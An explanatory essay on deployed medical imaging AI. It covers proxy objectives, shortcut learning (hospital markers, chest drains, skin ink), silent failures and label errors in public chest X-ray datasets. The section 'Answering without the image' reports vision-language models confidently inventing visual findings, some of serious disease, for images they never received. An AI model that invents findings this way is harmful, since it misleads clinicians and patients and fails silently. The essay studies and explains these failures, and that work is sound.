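# What deployed medical imaging AI reveals about proxy objectives and silent failure

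## What does an imaging AI do in a hospital, and how is it judged?

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and other images of the body for signs of disease. Most current products are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers run many past images through the network, each paired with an answer such as "cancer" or "no cancer", and adjust the numbers until the output matches the answers as closely as possible. Radiology, the specialty that reads medical images, adopted this method early because its images were already digital and most came with a written report from which developers could extract an answer.

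The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. The list passed 1,600 entries in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, or about three quarters, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Nearly all of the 1,430 took the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but generally does not have to show that patients fare better.

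An authorised product may not be used in any hospital, so the list is a poor guide to use. The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists, surveys the head of every radiology department in the UK. The College's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of departments used AI in the 2025 census, up from 69% a year earlier.

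### One mammogram, from scanner to decision

When a woman attends breast screening, the X-ray unit records how much radiation passes through the breast at each point. Software from the unit's manufacturer turns those readings into a picture, adjusting contrast and sharpening edges so that a human reader can see small structures. The picture therefore depends on the make of the machine and the version of its software before any AI analyses it.

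The picture goes into the hospital's image archive. *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes what should happen next. When the radiographer marks the examination as complete, a copy goes to an AI platform, a separately hosted system that can run products from several companies. The platform sends its result to the archive, often as an extra image with the marks drawn on it, and to the system where radiologists write their reports. A message that the analysis is finished then moves the examination onto the radiologist's worklist. The College wants all this to happen before a human reader opens the images.

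The network inside the AI product turns the pixel values into a score, say between 0 and 1. The score only has to be higher, on the whole, for women who have cancer than for women who do not. It need not be a probability, so a score of 0.4 does not have to mean that four in ten women with that score have cancer. The product compares the score with a threshold that the manufacturer or the hospital has set in advance. If the threshold is 0.40, the product flags an image that scores 0.41 but not one that scores 0.39, although the two images may be almost the same.

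A radiologist then looks at the images. She has information that many products lack, such as the woman's symptoms and other test results, and she decides whether to call the woman back for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Under the College's draft, she is legally responsible for that reading whether or not she used AI.

### The jobs these products do

The most common job is marking, in which the software outlines a suspicious spot and the person reading the scan judges it. In the College's census, 58% of departments used AI this way. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a recent example, a chest X-ray product that the FDA cleared in September 2026, which detects and locates suspected abnormalities.

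Other products sort the worklist, moving a scan with a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top. Under the FDA's definition, such triage software prioritises images for review and provides no other information from its analysis. A radiologist still reads every scan, so when the software misses a case, the diagnosis is delayed but not, in principle, lost, though the delay can matter a great deal with a haemorrhage. One product cleared in September 2026 flags ten findings on abdominal and pelvic scans, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026). American law separates triage from software that detects or characterises disease. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists four device types: triage software, image analysers, software that helps diagnose lesions suspicious of cancer, and software that combines detection with diagnosis.

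In breast screening, the software can also take the place of a person. Some European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram independently. In a step called arbitration, a further reader or a panel then settles disagreements or, at some centres, reviews every proposed recall. Double reading catches cancers that one reader would miss, but it doubles the labour when the vast majority of women screened are healthy. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes using AI to reduce this labour, either as one of the two readers or as a first filter that selects which mammograms get more human attention.

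Using AI to draft reports is newer, and only 11% of British departments did so in 2025. Nearly a quarter of those said it reduced their workload, the highest share for any use of AI in radiology. The FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports, as Imaging Technology News reported in *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). A rival's product got the same designation in November, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit a company to sell its product.

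In all of these uses except the filter, a person still looks at every image, but that may be changing. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), a short piece on a trade news site, reports that a breast screening product from the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 to report normal mammograms without direct review by a radiologist. How much protection a human reviewer gives depends on whether she would overrule the software when it is wrong. People often fail to do so, a tendency known as automation bias.

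### Ten thousand women

Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and 80 of them have breast cancer. The figures below, which are invented but realistic, show one AI product at two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, of 80 | 64 | 56 |
| Healthy women flagged, of 9,920 | 496 | 248 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 97.5% |
| Recall rate | 5.6% | 3.0% |
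| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 18.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.83% | 99.75% |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the AI flags, here 64 of 80. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag, here 9,424 of 9,920. The recall rate is the share of all screened women who go back for more tests. When a study tests the AI by itself, the recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the AI flags, here 560 of 10,000.

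A woman who has been screened would want to know how likely her result is to be right, and predictive values measure this. The positive predictive value is the chance that a woman the AI flags has cancer. At the lower threshold it is 64 out of 560, or about one in nine. The negative predictive value is the chance that a woman the AI does not flag is free of cancer, and it is very high, mostly because nearly all women are. Both values depend on how common the disease is. If the same product were used with the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 800 of 10,000 women have cancer, more than half of its flags would be right.

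Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is close to useless here because a program that never flagged anyone would be right 99.2% of the time.

Raising the threshold in the table spares 248 healthy women a recall but misses eight more cancers. No statistic can settle whether that is a good trade. Researchers who want to compare products without taking a position on the trade usually report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The 80 women who have cancer and the 9,920 who do not can be matched in 793,600 pairs, and the AUC is also the share of those pairs in which the woman with cancer has the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

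The AUC is the same in both columns of the table because moving the threshold does not change anyone's score. This is convenient for comparing products but a weakness for running a clinic. If a software update on the X-ray unit raised every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but more women would be called back.

All of these measures depend on knowing which 80 women have cancer. A study's reference standard is what it counts as the truth. A woman whom the programme calls back may have a biopsy, which shows almost conclusively whether she has cancer. A woman with a normal result has no biopsy, and if the readers missed her cancer, it is found later, perhaps as a lump she notices herself. A cancer diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round is called an interval cancer. Suppose 60 of the 80 cancers were found at screening and 20 in the interval,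 and the AI flagged 54 of the 60 and 10 of the 20. Its sensitivity would be 80% in a study that includes the interval cancers, but 90% in one that counts only cancers found at screening.

Yao and Chae summarise work by Moshina and colleagues, who ran a commercial AI product on 30,724 stored examinations from Norway's screening programme. The AUC was 0.93, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers. Moshina and colleagues also calculated that sending radiologists only the examinations the AI scored as high-risk would reduce human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The 2.7% is encouraging, but it leaves out interval cancers, so its reference standard is more forgiving than the one used for the AUC.

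### From health to a threshold

Breast cancer screening is meant to reduce the number of women who die of the disease, with as few as possible suffering needless treatment. Developers can't train a network directly on that outcome because it takes many years to observe and depends on surgery and drugs as well as on the image. They instead use a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the outcome they want. In practice, they use several layers of proxies.

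Diagnosis is a proxy for health. Finding a disease usually helps the patient, but some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed her, and finding one leads to an operation she didn't need. An AI that found more of these cancers would score higher on sensitivity without helping patients. Researchers seldom check whether better diagnosis leads to better health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of AI devices cleared in the United States, in imaging and elsewhere, and found three devices whose evaluation had measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

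The label, which is the answer attached to a training image, stands in for the diagnosis. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review of why good test results do not guarantee usefulness, a label may come from a tissue test, an expert's opinion, a diagnosis code, a clinical decision or a radiologist's report. A tissue test gives fairly direct evidence of disease, but a report records what one doctor wrote on one day, so a network trained on reports may reproduce local writing habits along with the signs of illness.

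The training loss is the quantity that the computer actually reduces. In a common version, the loss for an image is −log(p) if the label is "cancer" and −log(1 − p) if the label is "healthy", where p is the network's score. For a cancer, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all images. The formula doesn't take into account the reason for a score, so a feature that predicts the label without being the disease, known as a shortcut, lowers the loss just as well as a tumour does. The plain formula also doesn't treat a missed aggressive cancer as worse than a missed slow one.

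Last, a threshold turns scores into actions. Somebody chooses it using a particular set of images, and it can produce quite different numbers of missed cancers and false alarms on another hospital's images.

A proxy objective can diverge from the goal at any of these links, and some of these failures are harder to detect than others. Developers normally test a model against the same kind of label they trained it on. Such a test can reveal that a network fits its labels badly, but not that the labels fit the disease badly or that the diagnoses do patients no good, because it uses the same kind of label and doesn't check whether diagnosis helps. Detecting those problems requires better evidence from outside, such as biopsies, years of follow-up, or a trial that counts deaths.

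### Failing without an error message

A silent failure is a loss of accuracy that produces no error message and that users do not notice at the time. The product keeps delivering scores, and a low score on a missed cancer looks the same as a low score on a healthy breast. An outage of the AI platform is easier to notice because results stop arriving, the worklist stalls and someone reports the problem.

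A drop in sensitivity may be hard to notice. Suppose that, for the same 10,000 women, the product's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% while its specificity stays the same. It now flags 48 cancers instead of 64, so its total number of flags drops from 560 to 544. Chance alone moves that total by about 20 from one batch of 10,000 women to the next, so the daily count of flags will not reveal the 16 extra missed cancers.

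### How close to a patient?

Evidence about imaging AI comes from four stages of use, and the same finding means different things at each.

A research model is one that scientists built for a study and that no hospital has bought. In a test of a commercial product on stored images, researchers run software that is on the market over old examinations whose outcomes they already know. The Norwegian study is a test of this kind. Its radiologists had made their decisions before the AI produced any score, so it cannot show how they would have read the remaining examinations if the software had first removed most of the healthy women. In shadow mode, the product runs on current patients while the hospital hides its output from clinicians. This tests the product on today's scanners and patients, but does not show how clinicians would react to it. People act on the software's output only in live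 use.

Much of the evidence comes from tests outside live use. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports that, of 717 FDA-authorised radiology devices with available documentation, manufacturers had tested 33 prospectively, on patients enrolled during the study rather than on old files. A high score on stored images is therefore weak evidence of benefit.

Evidence of flaws calls for the same caution. A shortcut in a research model proves that training can produce one, but it does not prove that anyone was harmed. For a patient to be harmed, a hospital has to be using a commercial product with the same flaw, the error has to push the patient's score across the threshold, the clinician has to follow the output, and the patient's care has to be worse as a result.

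## Do imaging models learn the disease or something that accompanies it?

The training loss depends on the scores a network gives, not on its reasons for giving them. A network can therefore lower the loss by learning a shortcut, such as a feature that often accompanies the disease, instead of the disease itself.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays, one per patient. The first has many very ill inpatients, and 300 of its 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The second sees mostly outpatients, and only 10 have it. The hospitals use different X-ray machines, so their images differ slightly in brightness and sharpness. A model that can't detect pneumonia but can tell the machines apart gives every image its hospital's pneumonia rate as a score, which is 0.30 for the first hospital and 0.01 for the second.

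The pooled images contain 310 patients with pneumonia and 1,690 without, which makes 523,900 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In 297,000 pairs, the sick patient comes from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second, so the model ranks them correctly. In 7,000 pairs, the sick patient comes from the second hospital and the healthy one from the first, so the model ranks them incorrectly. In the other 219,900 pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and their scores tie, which counts as half a success. The AUC is therefore (297,000 + 109,950) ÷ 523,900, or about 0.78. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5.

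Recognising the hospital also lowers the training loss. A model that gave every patient the overall pneumonia rate, 0.155, would have an average loss of 0.43, and recognising the hospital reduces that to 0.33. Training therefore pushes the network to identify the hospital, and if the machine's signature is easier to detect than a faint shadow in the lung, the network will probably learn it first. The usual test on held-back images won't reveal this, because those images come from the same two hospitals.

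### The classic cases

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labeled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained a neural network on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images and tested it on new images from all three sources. They also tested a "trivial model" that ranked patients by hospital, without using the images.

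| Test images | AUC of the network | AUC of ranking by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.931 | 0.861 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 | 0.5 |
| NIH only | 0.733 | 0.5 |
| Indiana | 0.815 | 0.5 |

If a developer had reported only the first row, the network would have looked impressive. It had learned something about pneumonia, since it did as well at Mount Sinai as a network trained only there (0.802). But much of the 0.931 came from identifying which hospital an image came from.

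Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With pneumonia in 5% of patients at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise on the pooled images is solid, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error on its two figures overlap.

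A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department. The two used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time.

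Many developers made an extreme version of the same mistake during the COVID-19 pandemic. Images of the disease were scarce, so they took their positive images from one source and their negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind using 408 positive X-rays that other researchers had collected from journal figures and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH. The source of an image predicted its label perfectly, so a model could rely on any feature that distinguished the sources, such as the style of the left-right marker.

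DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 models did well on held-back images from the same sources as their training data but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The team then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The new marker raised the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a million-fold, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Models trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did badly on images from elsewhere. The team concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease.

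These were research models, like Zech's. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it on patients or only for research.

Treatment can also give a model a shortcut. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain to let it out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a research model trained on the public NIH images. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, so the team labelled the drains and measured performance again. The AUC was 0.87 overall,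 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Four in five of the cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model was weakest on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

As a demonstration, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained research models on knee X-rays to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The models more likely relied on traces that X-ray equipment and clinics leave in the images than on any sign of beer or beans in the knee. Those traces could help predict diet because people who attend different clinics have different habits.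 Zech's network also achieved an AUC of 0.73 for pneumonia among NIH patients, so a middling AUC doesn't by itself show that a network has found anything medical.

### Answering without the image

Some newer models take an image and a question and write an answer in words. The question is another source of shortcuts for these models. Someone who asks what type of fracture is visible on a chest X-ray has already revealed that there is a fracture, probably of a rib.

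The training loss does little to prevent a model from learning something that accompanies the disease instead of the disease itself. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a model that ignores the image can reach almost the same loss as one that uses it, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. The paper tested five commercial models in ten domains. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. The image improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain.

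In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six well-known tests, three of them medical, and asked four leading models of late 2025 the questions without telling them that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. This figure overstates the problem because some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. One of the medical tests has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75% on it with images would keep two thirds of its score by guessing at random.

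The team then trained a small language model, which cannot accept images, on the text of about 573,000 questions about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading image-and-text model and outscored radiologists by more than 10%, which luck can't explain. Unlike the radiologists, it had studied how this test words its questions and wrong answers. So the result discredits the test but doesn't show that the leading models ignore images.

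For a fairer comparison, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On a test about microscope images, 240 of 1,042 questions remained. The raw figure again overstates how much the models could answer from the text alone, because each question had five options and three models guessing at random would have eliminated about half. With images provided, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full test but 15.4% on the remaining questions. Random guessing would give 20%, so the filter seems to have kept questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer. On a medical examination test filtered in the same way, Google's Gemini 3 Pro still scored 52.3%, well above chance, so it was getting some information from the images.

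In the same study, researchers asked models 200 questions about images that did not exist, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's invented findings leaned towards serious disease, including melanoma and heart attacks. If an upload failed in a hospital that used such a model, the model could fail silently by writing a fluent report on an image it never received. However, these were general-purpose models answering test questions, and the study did not examine any authorised radiology product.

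### Ink on the skin

The case closest to practice involves a commercial melanoma classifier approved for the European market. Dermatologists photograph moles through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope, and they often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before cutting it out. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and her co-workers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without ink, and ran the pictures through the classifier.

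The software wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, it wrongly flagged only 3. Since the moles were the same each time, differences between patients can't explain the change. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the scores of benign moles and melanomas alike.

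The researchers suspect that inked melanomas were over-represented in the training images. That is plausible but unproven, and the software may instead react badly to marks it has seldom seen. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, found a similar weakness in the same product. They edited pictures of 130 moles and melanomas to add the small rulers that different manufacturers print on dermatoscope images. Four of the six rulers cut specificity from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means the software flagged every benign mole.

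Both experiments tested a commercial product on images prepared for the purpose, and no doctor acted on the output. They are direct evidence that irrelevant marks can change the product's decisions, but they don't show how often images with ink or rulers reach the software in clinics, or how many patients had an unnecessary operation as a result. Neither ink nor rulers made the software miss significantly more melanomas, which would have been the more dangerous error.

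There is strong evidence that training produces shortcuts, but the only evidence here that they persist in a commercial product comes from one melanoma classifier. Harm to patients is an inference, because none of the studies of pneumonia, COVID-19, collapsed lungs or moles documented a clinician acting on a shortcut-based prediction in live use.

### Race and sex

A patient's demographic group can also serve as a shortcut. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) showed that research models can infer a patient's race from X-rays. This becomes dangerous when race predicts the label for reasons other than disease. If doctors at one hospital have under-diagnosed a condition in Black patients, for example, a network trained on their diagnoses can lower its loss by giving those patients lower scores, which repeats the under-diagnosis.

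Developers can try to correct this by rebalancing the training data or by penalising the network for encoding race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang et al., 2024) found that corrections made at one site may not hold at another. That makes sense if a correction works by cancelling a local association between race and the label. The same correction can leave or create a gap between racial groups at a hospital where the association is weaker or reversed. A hospital that buys a "fair" model would therefore have to check it on its own patients.

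Some demographic gaps in performance arise because a shortcut is more common in one group than another. Researchers had found that models detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced a large part of this gap to chest drains, which were more common in one sex in the data. Once men and women in the test data had drains equally often, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A developer who had seen only the gap might have tried to remove information about sex from the network and left the drain shortcut in place.

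### How researchers catch a shortcut

The usual check is to test a model on images from hospitals that contributed nothing to its training. This exposed shortcuts in the pneumonia and COVID-19 models. But accuracy can also drop for other reasons, such as a different mix of patients, and DeGrave's team had to rule out several of them before blaming shortcuts. A model can also use a shortcut without losing accuracy at new hospitals. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects drains may do well at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well in new hospitals as in old ones, so a model that relied on either could pass the test.

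Altering images gives stronger evidence, because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the patient the same. The ink experiment and the marker swap both worked this way. But the researcher has to think of the right thing to change. DeGrave's team partly avoided this problem by training a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and back again, then checking what it had changed. The network changed the lungs, which was reassuring, but it also added and removed markers and altered the edges of the image.

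Artificially altering an image can change more than intended. *RoentMod* describes software that adds a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray. When its developers added one disease, existing models also gave higher scores for others. The models may have been using a shortcut, since some diseases often occur together in the training data, or the software may have added signs of the second disease along with the first.

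Subgroup tests compare a model's accuracy across kinds of patient or image, as Oakden-Rayner's team did with drains. They work only if the relevant feature has been recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records don't contain the subtle properties of the image signal that can degrade a model's performance. A model that is merely worse at certain diseases can also look unfair if those diseases are more common in some groups than in others. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with this by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels. It tested image-and-text models and showed that their average performance hid a collapse on particular findings.

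One way to look for unrecorded subgroups is to cluster images by the network's internal representations and check for clusters with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this with a model that detects collapsed lungs. In the high-error cluster, 17% of patients had a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method failed to separate groups they already knew to be different.

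Heat maps are probably the most tempting method and the least reliable. They colour the parts of an image that most influenced the score, and a user may feel reassured when the lungs are highlighted. DeGrave's heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs and sometimes the markers or the corners of the picture. Janizek told the Allen School that a system might appear to work well on a handful of X-rays, with its problems becoming visible only over many. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls the knee X-ray models' heat maps "spurious". Heat maps also show only where the influential parts of an image are, not what about them affected the score. Most regions of Zech's images contained clues to the hospital, so a highlighted patch over the lung could reflect pneumonia or just the way one hospital's equipment renders a lung.

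Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training a clinical model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can distinguish a dataset's COVID-19 images from the others, any model trained on that dataset could use the same property as a shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these tests could still contain shortcuts based on other properties.

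Removing a shortcut is harder than finding one. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more data may not help, because a larger collection can contain the same association. When Hill's team tried to eliminate the cues their knee models were using, the models learned others, according to Dartmouth Health, where the team worked. The most promising remedy is to keep the association out of the data from the start. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports DeGrave and Janizek's advice that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative images. Zech's experiment supports this advice, since the network trained on equal pneumonia rates did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training images. But it scored lower on the pooled images than the networks that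 used the hospital as a cue, so a developer who cares mainly about the published AUC has little reason to follow the advice.

### When context is evidence

A defender of these models could reply that doctors use context too, and that a network should not have to ignore it. A radiologist knows that pneumonia is more common on a ward than in an outpatient clinic and takes this into account when reading an unclear shadow. A portable X-ray also gives real information about the patient's health, because it often means that the patient was too ill to travel to the radiology department.

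DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that estimates that a patient is elderly and therefore rates COVID-19 as more likely. He said that this shortcut "is not wrong per se", but that doctors wouldn't expect it and couldn't see it. A doctor who reads a high score as a sign of disease in the lungs, and then also considers the patient's age, may count age twice.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of all patients at a hospital have pneumonia, but 30% of those on the wards do, and that a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds of pneumonia. A ward patient with the shadow then has a 56% chance of pneumonia, and a network that recognises ward X-rays could correctly report that figure. But a doctor who believes that the score reflects only the lungs will adjust it upwards because the patient is on a ward, and will end up at about 83%. Developers could avoid this double counting by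 giving the network age and location as explicit inputs, so that the doctor knows what the score already includes.

To be useful, context also has to distinguish between the patients a doctor is making decisions about. The trivial model reached an AUC of 0.861 across two hospitals by using the hospital each patient came from, but a doctor works in one of them, where that information is the same for every patient. The association between context and disease must hold wherever the product is used. Age will probably meet that condition for many diseases, but a metal token in the corner of the image will not.

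The drain and the ink are both connected to disease, but they fail for another reason. They are there because a doctor has already made a judgement about the patient. In any hospital, a drain is excellent evidence that a patient has had a collapsed lung. But a patient who arrives in the emergency department short of breath from a collapsed lung doesn't have a drain yet, and as Zech and colleagues warned, a model that relies on the drain may classify the lung as normal.

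## What do the labels and test scores stand in for?

A network can avoid every shortcut, learn exactly what its developers asked for, and still be of little use because they asked for the wrong thing. A test can go wrong in the same way if researchers carefully measure accuracy against a definition of disease that leaves out the most important cases.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography AI on stored images from 115,973 women screened by five NHS services, mostly in 2015 and 2016. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when the researchers counted only the cancers that the services had found at that visit. When they also counted cancers that came to light over the next 39 months, the same software's sensitivity on the same images was 54.1%.

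### Cancers that the readers missed

| How the cancer came to light | Cancers | Flagged by the AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening visit | 876 | 800 | 91.3% |
| As an interval cancer | 336 | 84 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening round | 789 | 198 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 1,082 | 54.1% |

The first row leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed, so the screening programme would score 100% on it by definition.

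Under the narrow definition, the AI also gets no credit for detecting something the readers missed. It flagged 282 of the 1,125 women whose cancers came to light later, and all 282 warnings count as false alarms under that definition. On the full list of 2,001 cancers, the first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7%, well below the AI's, but a developer using the narrow definition would conclude that the AI was worse than the programme's readers.

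The longer list is also flawed, because some of the cancers found three years later were probably invisible on the first mammogram or not yet there. The figure of 54.1% is therefore not the share of visible cancers that the AI caught. The AI also flagged about 6% of women without cancer, so it would have flagged a few of the future patients by chance. Its main score counted flagging the right woman as a success even if the AI had marked the wrong spot. At the two services where staff had recorded the position of each tumour, the AI had marked the tumour in 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged and 53.1% of the next-round cancers. Doctors who called a woman back to check the wrong spot might have found nothing there and missed her cancer.

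Even so, the comparison with human readers favours the AI. Per 1,000 women, it flagged 9.3 with cancer against the first reader's 7.5, with about ten more recalls. On women's first screens, where readers have no earlier images for comparison, it would have recalled 7.1% against the reader's 11.8% while finding about as many cancers. Kelly and colleagues also simulated using the AI in place of the second reader. Total reading time fell by 32% and the number of cancers flagged rose by 18–20%, although arbitration readings rose by 60%. The extra cancers were counted before arbitration, and an arbitrator could have dismissed some of them.

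### Labels taken from written reports

Developers of breast screening AI can draw labels from biopsies and follow-up, but for chest X-rays they have mostly relied on what a radiologist wrote. Two of the largest public collections are CheXpert, with 224,316 X-rays from Stanford, and MIMIC-CXR, with 377,110 from a hospital in Boston. Labeling that many images by hand was impractical, so software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports.

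According to *VisualCheXbert* (2021), the CheXpert labelling software searches the summary at the end of a report for each condition on a list and marks each one positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Blank means that the summary did not mention the condition. Developers who need a yes or no for every image often turn the blanks into noes.

This process can fail if the software misreads the report or if the report omits something visible in the image.

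Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found many cases where labelling software had misread the radiology report. For example, it labelled an X-ray as pneumonia although the report concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". They asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each dataset, 20 from each of six categories. The radiologists agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels overall, but with only 15–40% of the lung cancer labels. At least one radiologist disputed the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so some of the disputes arose because the images were hard to interpret, not because the labels were wrong.

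Omissions are harder to fix because they are normal medical practice. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) explains that a radiologist may leave out a finding because everyone already knows about it, or because it doesn't matter to the doctor who ordered the scan. A report that reads "no change compared to previous" may be adequate for the patient's doctor, but it contains no findings for the labelling software to extract.

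Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, measured omissions for one finding, an enlarged heart. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and judged the heart to be enlarged in 1,080, of which only 14 had been labeled as showing it. In about 95% of the misses, the original report did not mention whether the heart was enlarged. This miss rate is too extreme to apply to the whole collection, because 1,998 of the sampled X-rays were labeled "No Finding", leaving few that could have been labeled as showing an enlarged heart.

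These two audits looked for different errors, which is why they seem to disagree about whether the software or the reports are to blame. Most of Rafferty and Rajan's sample carried a disease label, so they mainly caught diseases that the software had wrongly added. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues started from enlarged hearts and caught missing labels. The enlarged-heart labels that MIMIC-CXR does include are usually right. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists agreed with 80% and 95% of them.

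Better software can correct the misreadings. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the new labels that differed from the existing ones and agreed with the new label in 72 cases. But a language model that reads only the report can't recover a finding the radiologist never wrote down.

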